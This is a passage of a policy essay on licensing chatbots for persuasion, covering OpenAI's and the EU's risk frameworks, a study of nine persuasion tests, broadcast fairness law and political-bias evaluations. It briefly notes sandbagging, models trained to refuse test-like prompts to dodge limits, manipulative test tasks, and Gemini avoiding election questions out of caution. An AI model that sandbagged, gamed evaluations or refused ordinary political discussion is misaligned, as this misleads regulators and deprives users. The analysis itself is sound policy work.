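OpenAI once had a stricter rule. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's persuasiveness as low, medium, high or critical. A medium model was as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A high one matched a "country-wide change agent", and a critical one could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower after safeguards were added, so a higher rating would have kept it off the market, much as a refused licence would.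 OpenAI also had to stop developing any model that remained critical.

The levels were hard to test. AI has since beaten champion debaters, which makes it more persuasive than typical human writing, but it is difficult to imagine an experiment that would show whether a model is as persuasive as a country-wide change agent.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Its recent models already had a medium rating for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so a rating one level higher would have blocked a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives reasons for the change, though the timing invites suspicion. The company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds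 of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit these criteria and that many of the risks from persuasion need society-wide solutions.

A manipulated election might well be impossible to remedy, but it kills nobody directly and has no obvious monetary cost. DeepMind also limits its framework to serious risks, but it kept manipulation in. The two companies seem to disagree about what counts as severe, and a legislature would have to define the term before anyone could choose a cut-off.

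No persuasion score now obliges OpenAI to do anything. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company instead relies on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a "higher-level societal and regulatory issue". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its research categories, the dangers it lists as needing more study. He has a point, since OpenAI moved nuclear risks to that list partly because it could not fully study them, and it could have done the same with persuasion.

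### The EU's Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* commit to assessing at least four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A company must analyse each risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until it is. The Code sets no persuasion score at which these duties begin or end.

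The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information, inspect models or recall them. A recall has much the same effect as withdrawing a licence, although the company never needed permission to release the model.

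At its third meeting, in 2026, the Commission's taskforce of signatories was still discussing how to forecast future capabilities and identify scenarios of harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Until companies and regulators agree on those scenarios, they have no defined task on which to test AI systems. China sets numerical pass marks for chatbots, but these apply to the content of the answers, not how persuasive they are.

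### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Automated tests seem an easier way to get a score. They replace human participants with another AI model, so they cost little and can include tasks that would be unethical to try on people. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models, ranging from a small version of Llama to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini played the listener in every test that needed one.

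Five tests require rational persuasion, which engages the listener's reasoning, while the other four have goals that require manipulation. The last column gives the correlation between models' ranks on each test and their ranks on general benchmarks of knowledge and instruction-following.

| Test | The model's task | Kind | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | Rational | 0.90 |
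| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two arguments | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Talk someone into eating less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Get a reluctant listener to agree to something harmless | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Make the listener say a codeword without noticing | Manipulative | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Con the listener out of money | Manipulative | −0.04 |
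| False Claim | Convince the listener of a false fact | Manipulative | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a debate | Manipulative | Not calculated |

The researchers compared the tests by rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Eight of the nine tests were reliable, meaning that the two halves of each test's questions ranked the models similarly. But the average correlation between those eight tests was only 0.25, or 0.29 after correcting for measurement noise. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

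A regulator could therefore get a repeatable score from any of the eight tests, but another test would probably rank the models differently. The tests agreed mainly that small models persuade badly. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran on their own machines and 0.00 among the five they accessed online through the providers' APIs. Five models allow only a rough estimate, but they include the most capable ones, which matter most for a licensing law.

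Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It would be among the first models to need a license if regulators tested rational persuasion, but would not need one if they tested manipulation.

Small changes to a test's settings also affected the results. Mislead Debate was the unreliable test, largely because the researchers had limited the length of each message. Removing the limit made the test reliable but changed the models' rankings considerably, with a correlation of only 0.21 between the two versions. In Reduce Meat, the models that did best with an easily persuaded listener tended to do worse with a stubborn one.

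The rational tests agreed fairly well with one another (0.56 on average), while the three reliable manipulative tests hardly agreed at all (0.03). Dementaviciute and colleagues call this pattern only indicative, because they tried 18 ways of grouping just eight tests, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings. A simulated listener may also react differently from a voter. The researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on only one test, Rationale, where the two matched 77% of the time.

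The Subjective Opinion test is the closest to what a persuasion licence would regulate, but it ranks models in almost the same order as general ability does. A licence triggered by that test would in practice cover capable models of every kind. Altman asked Congress for that kind of licence in 2023, and it would need no theory about public opinion.

### Ability and willingness

Results on the manipulative tests disagreed partly because some models refused the task. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay. The researchers scored refusals as zero, and when they excluded them, the average correlation between the eight tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

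Many refusals were harder to spot. In False Claim, the model has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer, and the listener then answers the question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, against 63% for the median model. If the corrections misled nobody, its overall success rate would be about 33%:

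overall success = 36% × 91% ≈ 33%

With a legal limit of 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass comfortably if the regulator tested the model as released, but fail badly if it tested the model's underlying ability. Across all fifteen models, those that declined more often scored lower, with a correlation of −0.81, so the test mostly ranked the models by how often they complied.

Testing the model as released measures what users encounter and rewards developers for building safeguards. But a developer who wants to stay under a limit can train the model to decline anything that resembles the test. How readily a model complies with requests to persuade also changes between versions. The research group FAR.AI reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that newer GPT and Claude models had become better at refusing harmful requests, while Gemini had got worse.

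Testing ability avoids that problem. OpenAI does this for the risks it still tracks, using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way round the refusals. A regulator would need the developer's cooperation to get such a version. Even that may not be enough, because a model may perform differently in a test than in real use. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and lists it as a danger that needs research. A licence based on ability also gives the developer no credit for safeguards, because they don't change the score.

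Which version of a model the regulator should test depends on who controls it. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the regulator should test the released version and include serious attempts to get round its refusals. Users can train an open-weight model to stop refusing, so the regulator should test only what the model can do without refusals. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI already combined the two approaches by running the same tests before and after adding safeguards. The results without safeguards guided how well the company protected the model from theft, and the results with safeguards determined whether the company could release it.

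For ordinary political argument, the choice matters less than these figures suggest, because models rarely refused the rational tests and the released version therefore shows nearly the full ability. Testing for open argument would mostly avoid the problem of refusals, which would arise constantly in testing for manipulation, but it would measure lawful speech.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a regulator decides to test on people after all, and wants to tell apart two models whose effects differ by two percentage points. Each participant either supports a policy after the conversation or does not, and opinion is near 50%. The regulator accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of people each model has to talk to is:

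n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² = 9,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split (0.5 × 0.5), and the 2 is there because chance affects both groups. The gap between the models is squared, so halving it quadruples the number of people needed.

| Gap to detect | People per model |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 |
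| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 1,568 |
| 10 points | 392 |

Checking one model against a fixed limit takes no fewer participants, because the regulator needs 9,800 people to talk to the model and another 9,800 in a comparison group. If participants also give their opinion beforehand, and that answer correlates at 0.7 with their final one, the number needed in each group falls by about half, to 5,000.

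The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 participants, were large enough to detect two-point differences between seven models without that saving. Company tests are much smaller. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in Britain, of whom 421 used a chatbot and 189 read cards. The study found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no result near the alert threshold. But even if 421 people had talked to each model, the study could reliably have detected only a gap of about 10 points or more on a yes-or-no question. It would probably have missed a five-point increase in persuasiveness from the old model to the new one.

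DeepMind's results suggest testing separately in each country, and persuasiveness also depends on the issue. Testing one version of one model on ten issues in three countries, with 19,600 people for each combination, would take 588,000 participants. Averaging over the issues would require far fewer, but it could hide the fact that a model is very persuasive on immigration and ordinary on everything else.

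### False alarms and misses

Any cut-off will catch some models whose true scores are below it and miss some whose true scores are above it. Suppose an agency tests 100 models, 90 of them truly two points below the legal limit and 10 truly two points above. Under the same 5% standard as before, the errors depend on the size of the test and on who has the burden of proof.

| When a model needs a licence | People per group | Models wrongly caught, of 90 | Models missed, of 10 |
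|---|---|---|---|
| Its measured score is above the limit | 1,000 | 17 | 2 |
| Its measured score is above the limit | 9,800 | 0 | 0 |
| The agency proves it is above the limit | 1,000 | 0 | 9 |
| The agency proves it is above the limit | 9,800 | 0 | 2 |
| The developer fails to prove it is below | 1,000 | 77 | 0 |
| The developer fails to prove it is below | 9,800 | 18 | 0 |

With 1,000 people per group, nearly every model avoids licensing if the agency bears the burden of proof, and nearly every model needs a licence if the developer bears it. Licensing normally puts the burden on the applicant, so small companies that could not afford a large study would suffer most.

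In the hypothetical campaign described earlier, where 1% of 10 million voters talk to a chatbot, failing to flag a system two points over the threshold would do little damage. Two extra points of immediate effect would move another 200 votes. A false alarm would do far more harm, because it could suspend a service that tens of millions of people use, mostly for things other than politics, until the company passes a second test or obtains a licence.

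The comparison changes if the model is far over the limit or reaches many more people. A gap of 10 points would move 1,000 extra votes, and the agency could detect it with only 392 people in each group. So if the agency sets a threshold at all, it should set one that only large gaps exceed. But the harm depends even more on how many people talk to the chatbot, so no cut-off on the score alone can do what the drink-driving limit does.

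### Training compute as a substitute

Lawmakers could avoid persuasion tests by basing the threshold on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act already does something similar for general capability, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations and placing extra duties on its developer. A developer knows the figure before training ends, and nobody has to recruit participants or define manipulation.

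Compute, though, is a crude measure of persuasion. Judging by the British experiments, a model needs about 18 times as much compute to become two points more persuasive, and post-training an open-weight model for persuasion had the same effect as a 27-fold increase in compute. A compute threshold low enough to cover such post-trained models would also cover a vast number of harmless ones.

The link between training compute and general ability may also be weakening. OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". General ability also doesn't predict all the persuasion scores. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that it predicted success in political argument very well but did not predict success at conning a listener out of money, though refusals partly explain that result.

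Compute would make more sense as a way to choose which models to test. A regulator could test every model above a certain amount of training compute, plus any smaller model that its developer had post-trained to persuade. The second rule would depend on developers reporting this post-training, and a propagandist who had retrained a downloaded model would have no reason to report it.

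## What public-interest duties required of broadcasters and would require of chatbots

American broadcasters have had to meet certain duties as conditions of their licences: give rival candidates equal opportunities for airtime, cover public issues from more than one side, refrain from deliberately faking news, and answer for their programmes at renewal. The FCC almost never took away a licence for breaching these duties. The duties were also designed for programmes that anyone could watch, whereas a chatbot conversation is private and the user chooses the subject.

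### Equal time for candidates

Under the equal-time rule in section 315 of the Communications Act, a station that lets a candidate for public office use its airtime must give other candidates for the same office an equal opportunity on the same terms if they ask within a week. If the first candidate's time was free, theirs must be too. The station may not censor what the candidates say.

In 1959 the FCC applied the equal-time rule even to news film, ruling that Lar Daly, a fringe candidate for mayor of Chicago, was entitled to airtime because stations had shown clips of the incumbent at work. Within months Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events. Since then the rule has mattered mainly for advertisements and entertainment. When Kamala Harris appeared on NBC's *Saturday Night Live* three days before the 2024 election, the network gave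 Donald Trump free time during its sports coverage the next day. The scope of the interview exemption is again in dispute, because in 2026 the FCC began an equal-time inquiry into the talk show *The View*, according to *Comments of American Civil Liberties Union, Future of Free Speech* (Leventoff, Sanders and colleagues, 2026).

### The fairness doctrine

The fairness doctrine, which lasted from 1949 to 1987, required stations to cover controversial issues that mattered to their communities and to give contrasting views on them a reasonable opportunity to be heard. The FCC's *Broadcast radio and television*, a chapter of a 2011 report led by the journalist Steven Waldman, explains that stations had wide latitude in how they did this. Nobody had a general right of reply, and the balance could come from a different programme on another day. Stricter rules covered personal attacks (the subject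 of *Red Lion*) and stations that endorsed a candidate.

Anyone could complain to the FCC, which would then ask the station to respond. The station spent time and paid legal fees even if the complaint failed. A station that lost usually had to give away airtime, and one that refused to cooperate risked its licence.

A federal appeals court upheld the FCC's repeal of the fairness doctrine on policy grounds in 1989, without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional (Magarian 2012). The rules on personal attacks and political endorsements remained in force until 2000, when the same court ordered the FCC to abolish them.

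### News distortion

The FCC developed its policy against news distortion in the late 1960s. In 1968, the CBS documentary *Hunger in America* showed a baby who the narrator said was dying of starvation. The baby was premature, and the FCC found no evidence that he had starved. It still declined to punish CBS, writing that "no Government agency can authenticate the news, or should try to do so".

The FCC acts on a complaint of news distortion only when there is evidence from outside the broadcast, such as a memo or an employee's testimony, that the station's management deliberately falsified its coverage of a significant event. A mistaken or one-sided report is not enough. Few complainants have had such evidence, and the FCC has found distortion only a handful of times.

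### Review at renewal

In the 1970s stations had to renew their licences every three years, and the FCC told them in detail how to earn renewal. Managers had to interview community leaders about local problems. FCC staff could renew a television licence without referring it to the commissioners only if at least 10% of the station's programming was non-entertainment. Some broadcasters resented this, but Steve Schwaid, a television news director, told the FCC that lunches with local leaders had given journalists story ideas they would not have found in the newsroom.

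The FCC dropped these requirements for radio in 1981 and for television in 1984, and in 1996 Congress extended licence terms to eight years. Stations still had to list the programmes in which they covered local issues, and one station in the Midwest included a casting call for *America's Next Top Model* at a sushi lounge. The FCC rarely saw these lists, because stations only had to certify that they kept them.

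In more than 75 years, the FCC granted well over 100,000 licence renewals and refused only four for failure to meet public-interest duties on programming. One was for the television station WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi. Alabama's public television stations lost their licences for excluding black people from programming decisions, and a San Diego radio station lost its licence in 1980 for carrying almost no news or public affairs. The fourth, a religious radio station in Media, Pennsylvania, had distorted public issues and broken a promise to air an interfaith programme.

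Between 2004 and 2007, citizens filed 224 challenges to television licence renewals, and FCC staff rejected every one they ruled on. A Georgetown University study found that a decision took 568 days on average. One radio station in Virginia kept its licence although an executive had switched on the transmitter only ten times in six and a half years, usually for about 15 minutes, to give the station's name, describe the view from the mountaintop and sometimes tell jokes.

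The FCC's main reason for restraint was the First Amendment. Broadcast Law Blog describes a challenge to a California radio station over a host who was allegedly abusive to callers. The FCC rejected the challenge because it was wary of second-guessing programming decisions. Stations may have behaved well to avoid trouble, so the small number of refusals does not prove that the duties had no effect. But by 2011 a third of commercial television stations carried less than half an hour of local news a day, or none.

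### The case of WLBT

WLBT is the strongest example of the public-interest duty having a good effect. The station openly supported segregation, though about 45% of the people in its main service area were black. In 1955 it cut off a network programme on race relations during an appearance by the top lawyer of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and showed a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble".

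When the licence came up for renewal in 1964, Everett Parker of the United Church of Christ organised volunteers to monitor the station secretly for a week. The church and two local black leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert L. T. Smith, then asked the FCC to refuse renewal. The FCC replied that viewers had no right to take part because they had no economic or technical stake, and it renewed the licence for a year.

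In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that viewers could challenge a renewal and ordered a hearing. Warren Burger, who later wrote *Tornillo* as chief justice, wrote the opinion. The FCC held the hearing, put the burden of proof on the challengers and renewed the licence again. In 1969 the appeals court cancelled the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applicants. A racially mixed non-profit group took over the station in 1971 and soon hired William Dilday, the first black general manager of an American television station.

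The FCC cited the ruling as recently as May 2026, when it issued a notice to remind broadcasters of their duties as public trustees. But the FCC had twice sided with the station, so the credit belongs to the citizens who gathered the evidence and the court that let them use it. The abuse was also flagrant. A regulator would find it much harder to decide whether a chatbot's answers on taxation lean slightly to one side.

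### Whether the doctrine widened or chilled debate

In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged the debate it was supposed to promote. A station that covered a controversy might have to give somebody free airtime, which it could usually avoid by not covering the controversy. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Chilling the Internet?*, retell one of the FCC's examples, a California referendum on bottle recycling. The drinks industry prepared advertisements against the proposal. The proposal's supporters wired 500 stations, demanding that any station that ran the advertisements give them twice as much airtime for free, and two-thirds of the stations then refused the advertisements. Most of the FCC's other evidence was testimony from broadcasters, who had an interest in repeal.

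Hazlett and Sosa looked for firmer evidence in radio station formats, counting news, talk and public affairs as informational. On AM radio, the share of informational formats rose from 4.29% in 1975 to 27.60% in 1995, and 20.89 points of that rise came after the fairness doctrine was repealed in 1987. The share grew by about 0.2 points a year before the repeal and 2.6 points a year afterwards. By contrast, it hardly changed when the FCC dropped its guidelines on non-entertainment programming in 1981.

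The repeal took effect everywhere at once, so no stations remained under the doctrine for comparison, and radio was changing in other ways. Music was moving to FM, which sounds better, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Satellites had made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations, and Rush Limbaugh's conservative show went national in 1988. The FM figures suggest that these changes mattered, because the doctrine ended on FM too, but the share of informational formats there rose only from 4.64% to 7.39% over the same twenty years.

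The political scientist Jeffrey Berry and the sociologist Sarah Sobieraj give commercial reasons for the later growth of talk radio. They point to a 1996 law that let companies own many more stations, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Sounds about right*. They also write that for many stations "music became unprofitable", in an article summarised by The Wilson Quarterly (2012). The 1996 law cannot explain Hazlett and Sosa's numbers, which end in 1995, but the decline of music on AM can explain part of them. However, FM had overtaken AM in listening by 1979, and talk did not start to grow rapidly for another eight years. Most likely, AM stations needed a new format, satellites supplied a cheap one, and the repeal removed the risk of running it.

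The growth of talk radio did not necessarily widen debate. Halpin, Heidbreder and colleagues (2007) found that 91% of weekday talk on the news and talk stations of the five largest commercial owners was conservative. *From the Dial to the Aisle* (Pienkny, 2025) estimates talk radio's effect on elections by comparing counties where it had more or less room to grow after the 1987 repeal. The quarter of counties with the most predicted growth moved 4.1 percentage points further towards Republican presidential candidates than the quarter with the least. The two groups had not been diverging before the repeal, which supports the estimate, though other changes in the 1990s could have affected them differently.

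The doctrine therefore seems to have suppressed political talk on both sides, and its repeal increased such talk mainly on one side. A balance duty for chatbots could similarly reduce political discussion if companies found it safer to have their models avoid politics.

### Due impartiality in Britain

Britain still has the kind of duty that America dropped. Ofcom, the communications regulator, requires licensed television and radio services to present news with "due impartiality" and to include a range of views on major political controversies. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme, so broadcasters need not give every view equal time. They can also balance one programme with another if they link the two clearly and broadcast them close enough together.

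GB News, which employs several politicians as presenters, has tested these rules in court twice. Wilkins (2025) describes the first case in *High Court overturns Ofcom's decisions on breach of due impartiality rules*. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, had read out the verdict in a civil case against Donald Trump on one show and interviewed a reporter about murders in Nottingham on another. Ofcom found that he had acted as a newsreader, which politicians may do only in exceptional cases, and that news from a politician was inherently partial. Mrs Justice Collins Rice quashed both decisions in February 2025. She held that the show was a current affairs programme, not a news programme, and that Ofcom had to judge impartiality from the full context, not just from who was speaking.

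Ofcom withdrew three more decisions against GB News and proposed a stricter rule. After broadcasters warned of a "de facto ban" on politicians as presenters, Ofcom settled for new guidance, Charlotte Tobitt reported in Press Gazette.

GB News lost the second case, before the same judge, on 4 December 2026. In February 2024 the channel let an audience question Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Ofcom fined it £100,000 for giving him a "mostly uncontested platform" before an election. GB News said it had planned a similar programme with Labour, but that Labour put the idea on hold once Ofcom began to investigate. "There was no plan B," the judge answered, according to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026). The judgment came 29 months after the election, and the channel is considering an appeal.

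Ofcom can act faster during campaigns. Its election committee considers complaints that might need a remedy before polling day, such as one in June 2026 about a by-election candidate whom the BBC had left off a discussion panel (Ofcom, 2026).

Other critics think Ofcom is too soft. Mortimer (2026), in *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, reports that a former head of standards at Ofcom accused it of a "two tier" approach that favours GB News. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, recounts how Ofcom's new chair, Ian Cheshire, responded to such criticism in Parliament by encouraging two of the critics to "set up a left-wing version of GB News". That would replace balance within each channel with balance between channels, which works only for people who watch more than one. The same objection would apply to a market with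 one conservative chatbot and one liberal one.

### Balance in a conversation the user steers

The equal-time rule carries over easily to advertising. If a chatbot company sold space to one candidate, the rule could require it to offer the others the same space at the same price. The rule makes little sense for the chatbot's own answers. If 80% of questions about an election concerned candidate A and 20% concerned candidate B, the chatbot would have to make its answers about B four times as long to give both candidates the same number of words. A workable rule would require the chatbot to answer the same question about each candidate with the same care, and to name every candidate when somebody asks who is standing.

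The first part of the fairness doctrine, the duty to cover controversial issues, would stop a chatbot from refusing to discuss politics. Companies can be tempted to avoid the subject even without a regulator. In 2024 Google restricted its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections out of caution, much as the California stations refused the bottle advertisements.

The second part, the duty to present contrasting views, is harder to apply to chatbots. A station could balance its output over weeks because its viewers shared one schedule. If half of a chatbot's users were on the left and half on the right, it could agree with every user and still be balanced overall, but each user would hear only one side. A regulator would have to judge balance within a conversation, or at least across what one user receives.

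Yet many users want one side. Someone who asks for a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage doesn't want it to include the case against, while someone who asks whether the minimum wage should rise is better served by a balanced answer. Britain's word "due" fits this difference well because it ties the duty to the kind of request. But a company could not defend a slanted answer to an open question by saying that the user was free to ask for the other side later. That would repeat GB News's failure to have a backup plan, because many users never ask.

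Any balance duty also requires someone to decide which issues are controversial. The FCC had to decide this before it could rule on a fairness complaint. A chatbot regulator would, in effect, decide which questions a model may answer plainly and which it must present as disputed.

### How developers test for even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers on whether the chatbot voiced political opinions as its own, covered only one side, inflamed the user's view, dismissed it, or refused without good reason. By this measure, the GPT-5 models were about 30% less biased than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions produced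 the most biased answers. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That estimate counts all answers, including recipes and computer code, so it does not measure how often political answers are biased.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as to argue that a health law works and to argue that it fails. A version of Claude compared the two answers for depth, quality and willingness to help. It also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and models refused.

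| Model | Even-handed (%) | Acknowledges opposing views (%) | Refuses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96 | 34 | Near 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | 46 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 28 | 3 |
| Llama 4 | 66 | 31 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. All of these models date from 2025.

The first two columns measure different duties. The first measures even-handedness, and a model can be perfectly even-handed by writing an equally good one-sided essay for each side or by agreeing with every user. The fairness doctrine required contrasting views to reach the same audience, which is closer to what the second column measures. No model in the table reached 50% on that measure, so a regulator who adopted it might fail them all, although most would pass under the first.

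Both companies also used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of the answers, more often than human graders agreed with each other. But voters might disagree with both models. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. An accurate answer can favour one party, so perceived slant does not prove bias, but a regulator would have to choose between the public's judgement and a model's.

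### Who could complain, and about what record

The FCC and Ofcom rely largely on complaints, and a candidate who suffers from a slanted broadcast can get the recording. A chatbot regulator could not rely on complaints, because a candidate may never find out that a chatbot described them unfairly in private conversations, and users who agree with the chatbot's answers are unlikely to complain.

Researchers could instead adapt the approach of Everett Parker's volunteers by putting matched questions to a chatbot from many test accounts and keeping the answers. But they would miss some of what real users receive, because a chatbot may adapt to a user's earlier conversations. The regulator would also need samples of real conversations with names removed, or transcripts that users chose to donate. It would then hold records of citizens' private conversations about politics, a danger that broadcast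 regulation never created.

The news-distortion policy would be easier to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot company leaves written evidence of its intentions. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and began publishing its prompts. A licence could require every company to keep its system prompts and training guidelines for inspection. A regulator could then look for a deliberate order to mislead without grading political answers. Like the FCC's policy, this would miss unintended slant.

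At renewal, these documents and the results of bias tests would replace the broadcasters' lists of programmes. The station with the sushi lounge shows why the company should not choose what goes into the file. The licence term would also have to be short. An eight-year licence granted when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would not yet have come up for renewal, although OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times.

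### Neutrality as a condition of government purchase

The US government already imposes a neutrality condition on the AI it buys. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a company breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for the cost of removing the model. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025.

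The order lets companies show they are open about a model's built-in judgements by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and test results. A licensing agency could copy this approach, which is less intrusive than grading answers. The wording of the order's neutrality principle is less suitable to copy. Its one example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the order's introduction lists other ideas associated with the left and none associated with the right. A later president could keep the principle and replace the examples.

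The two principles can also conflict. If one party disputes a well-supported finding about the climate or an election result, an official can call an answer that states the finding plainly either truthful or partisan. The government has more freedom to set terms as a buyer than as a regulator, and a company that rejects those terms can still sell to everyone else. Under a licensing law with the same terms, the company would have to satisfy the official or shut the service down.

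## How licensing came to protect established firms

A licensing agency decides who may enter a market, and the firms already in it gain when the agency keeps others out. In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, at the public's expense. Economists have long treated American broadcasting as an example, and in late 2026 an adviser to President Trump made the same charge against a proposed AI law.

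### How capture works

The modern theory comes from a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. According to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, the article undermined the idea that regulation exists only to correct market failures, though Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Because the state can forbid competition and a firm cannot, Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to ask for control over entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

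Firms tend to win contests over licensing rules because there are few of them and each has a lot at stake. Suppose a rule raises the price of a chatbot by $2 a year for 100 million users, and four companies split the extra $200 million equally. Each company gains $50 million a year, which can pay for many lobbyists, but few users will spend time fighting a $2 increase.

Firms can also reward officials with jobs after they leave office, as ProMarket (2021) notes. In 2011, four months after voting to let Comcast take over NBC Universal, FCC commissioner Meredith Attwell Baker announced that she was leaving to work for Comcast. The prospect of such a job does not always make officials lenient. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had on average been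 tougher than those who stayed, perhaps because toughness showed their skills.

Regulators also depend on firms for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this makes AI regulation especially prone to capture, because the technology changes quickly and policymakers who know they don't understand it ask the dominant companies for advice. The companies decide what to tell them. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes an admission by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the hundreds of pages his company publishes on its models' risks: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

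A rule can favour large firms even if nobody lobbied for it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford the trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires far more easily than small ones can, and the cost of complying with the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

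Carpenter and Moss (2013), the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require more evidence of capture than a rule that suits a large firm. A critic has to say what the public interest required, show that the regulation moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and did something that plausibly caused it. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, most claims of capture never try to show causation. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, in which the industry reduces the public benefit without eliminating it. Abolishing the regulation makes sense only when capture is strong.

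### The Radio Act of 1927

In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, the economist Thomas Hazlett (1990) argued that the law Congress passed to regulate radio gave politicians the discretion they wanted over who could broadcast and established stations the protection they wanted from newcomers. He disputes nearly all of the usual account, in which radio descended into chaos after the courts took away Herbert Hoover's powers and Congress stepped in to restore order.

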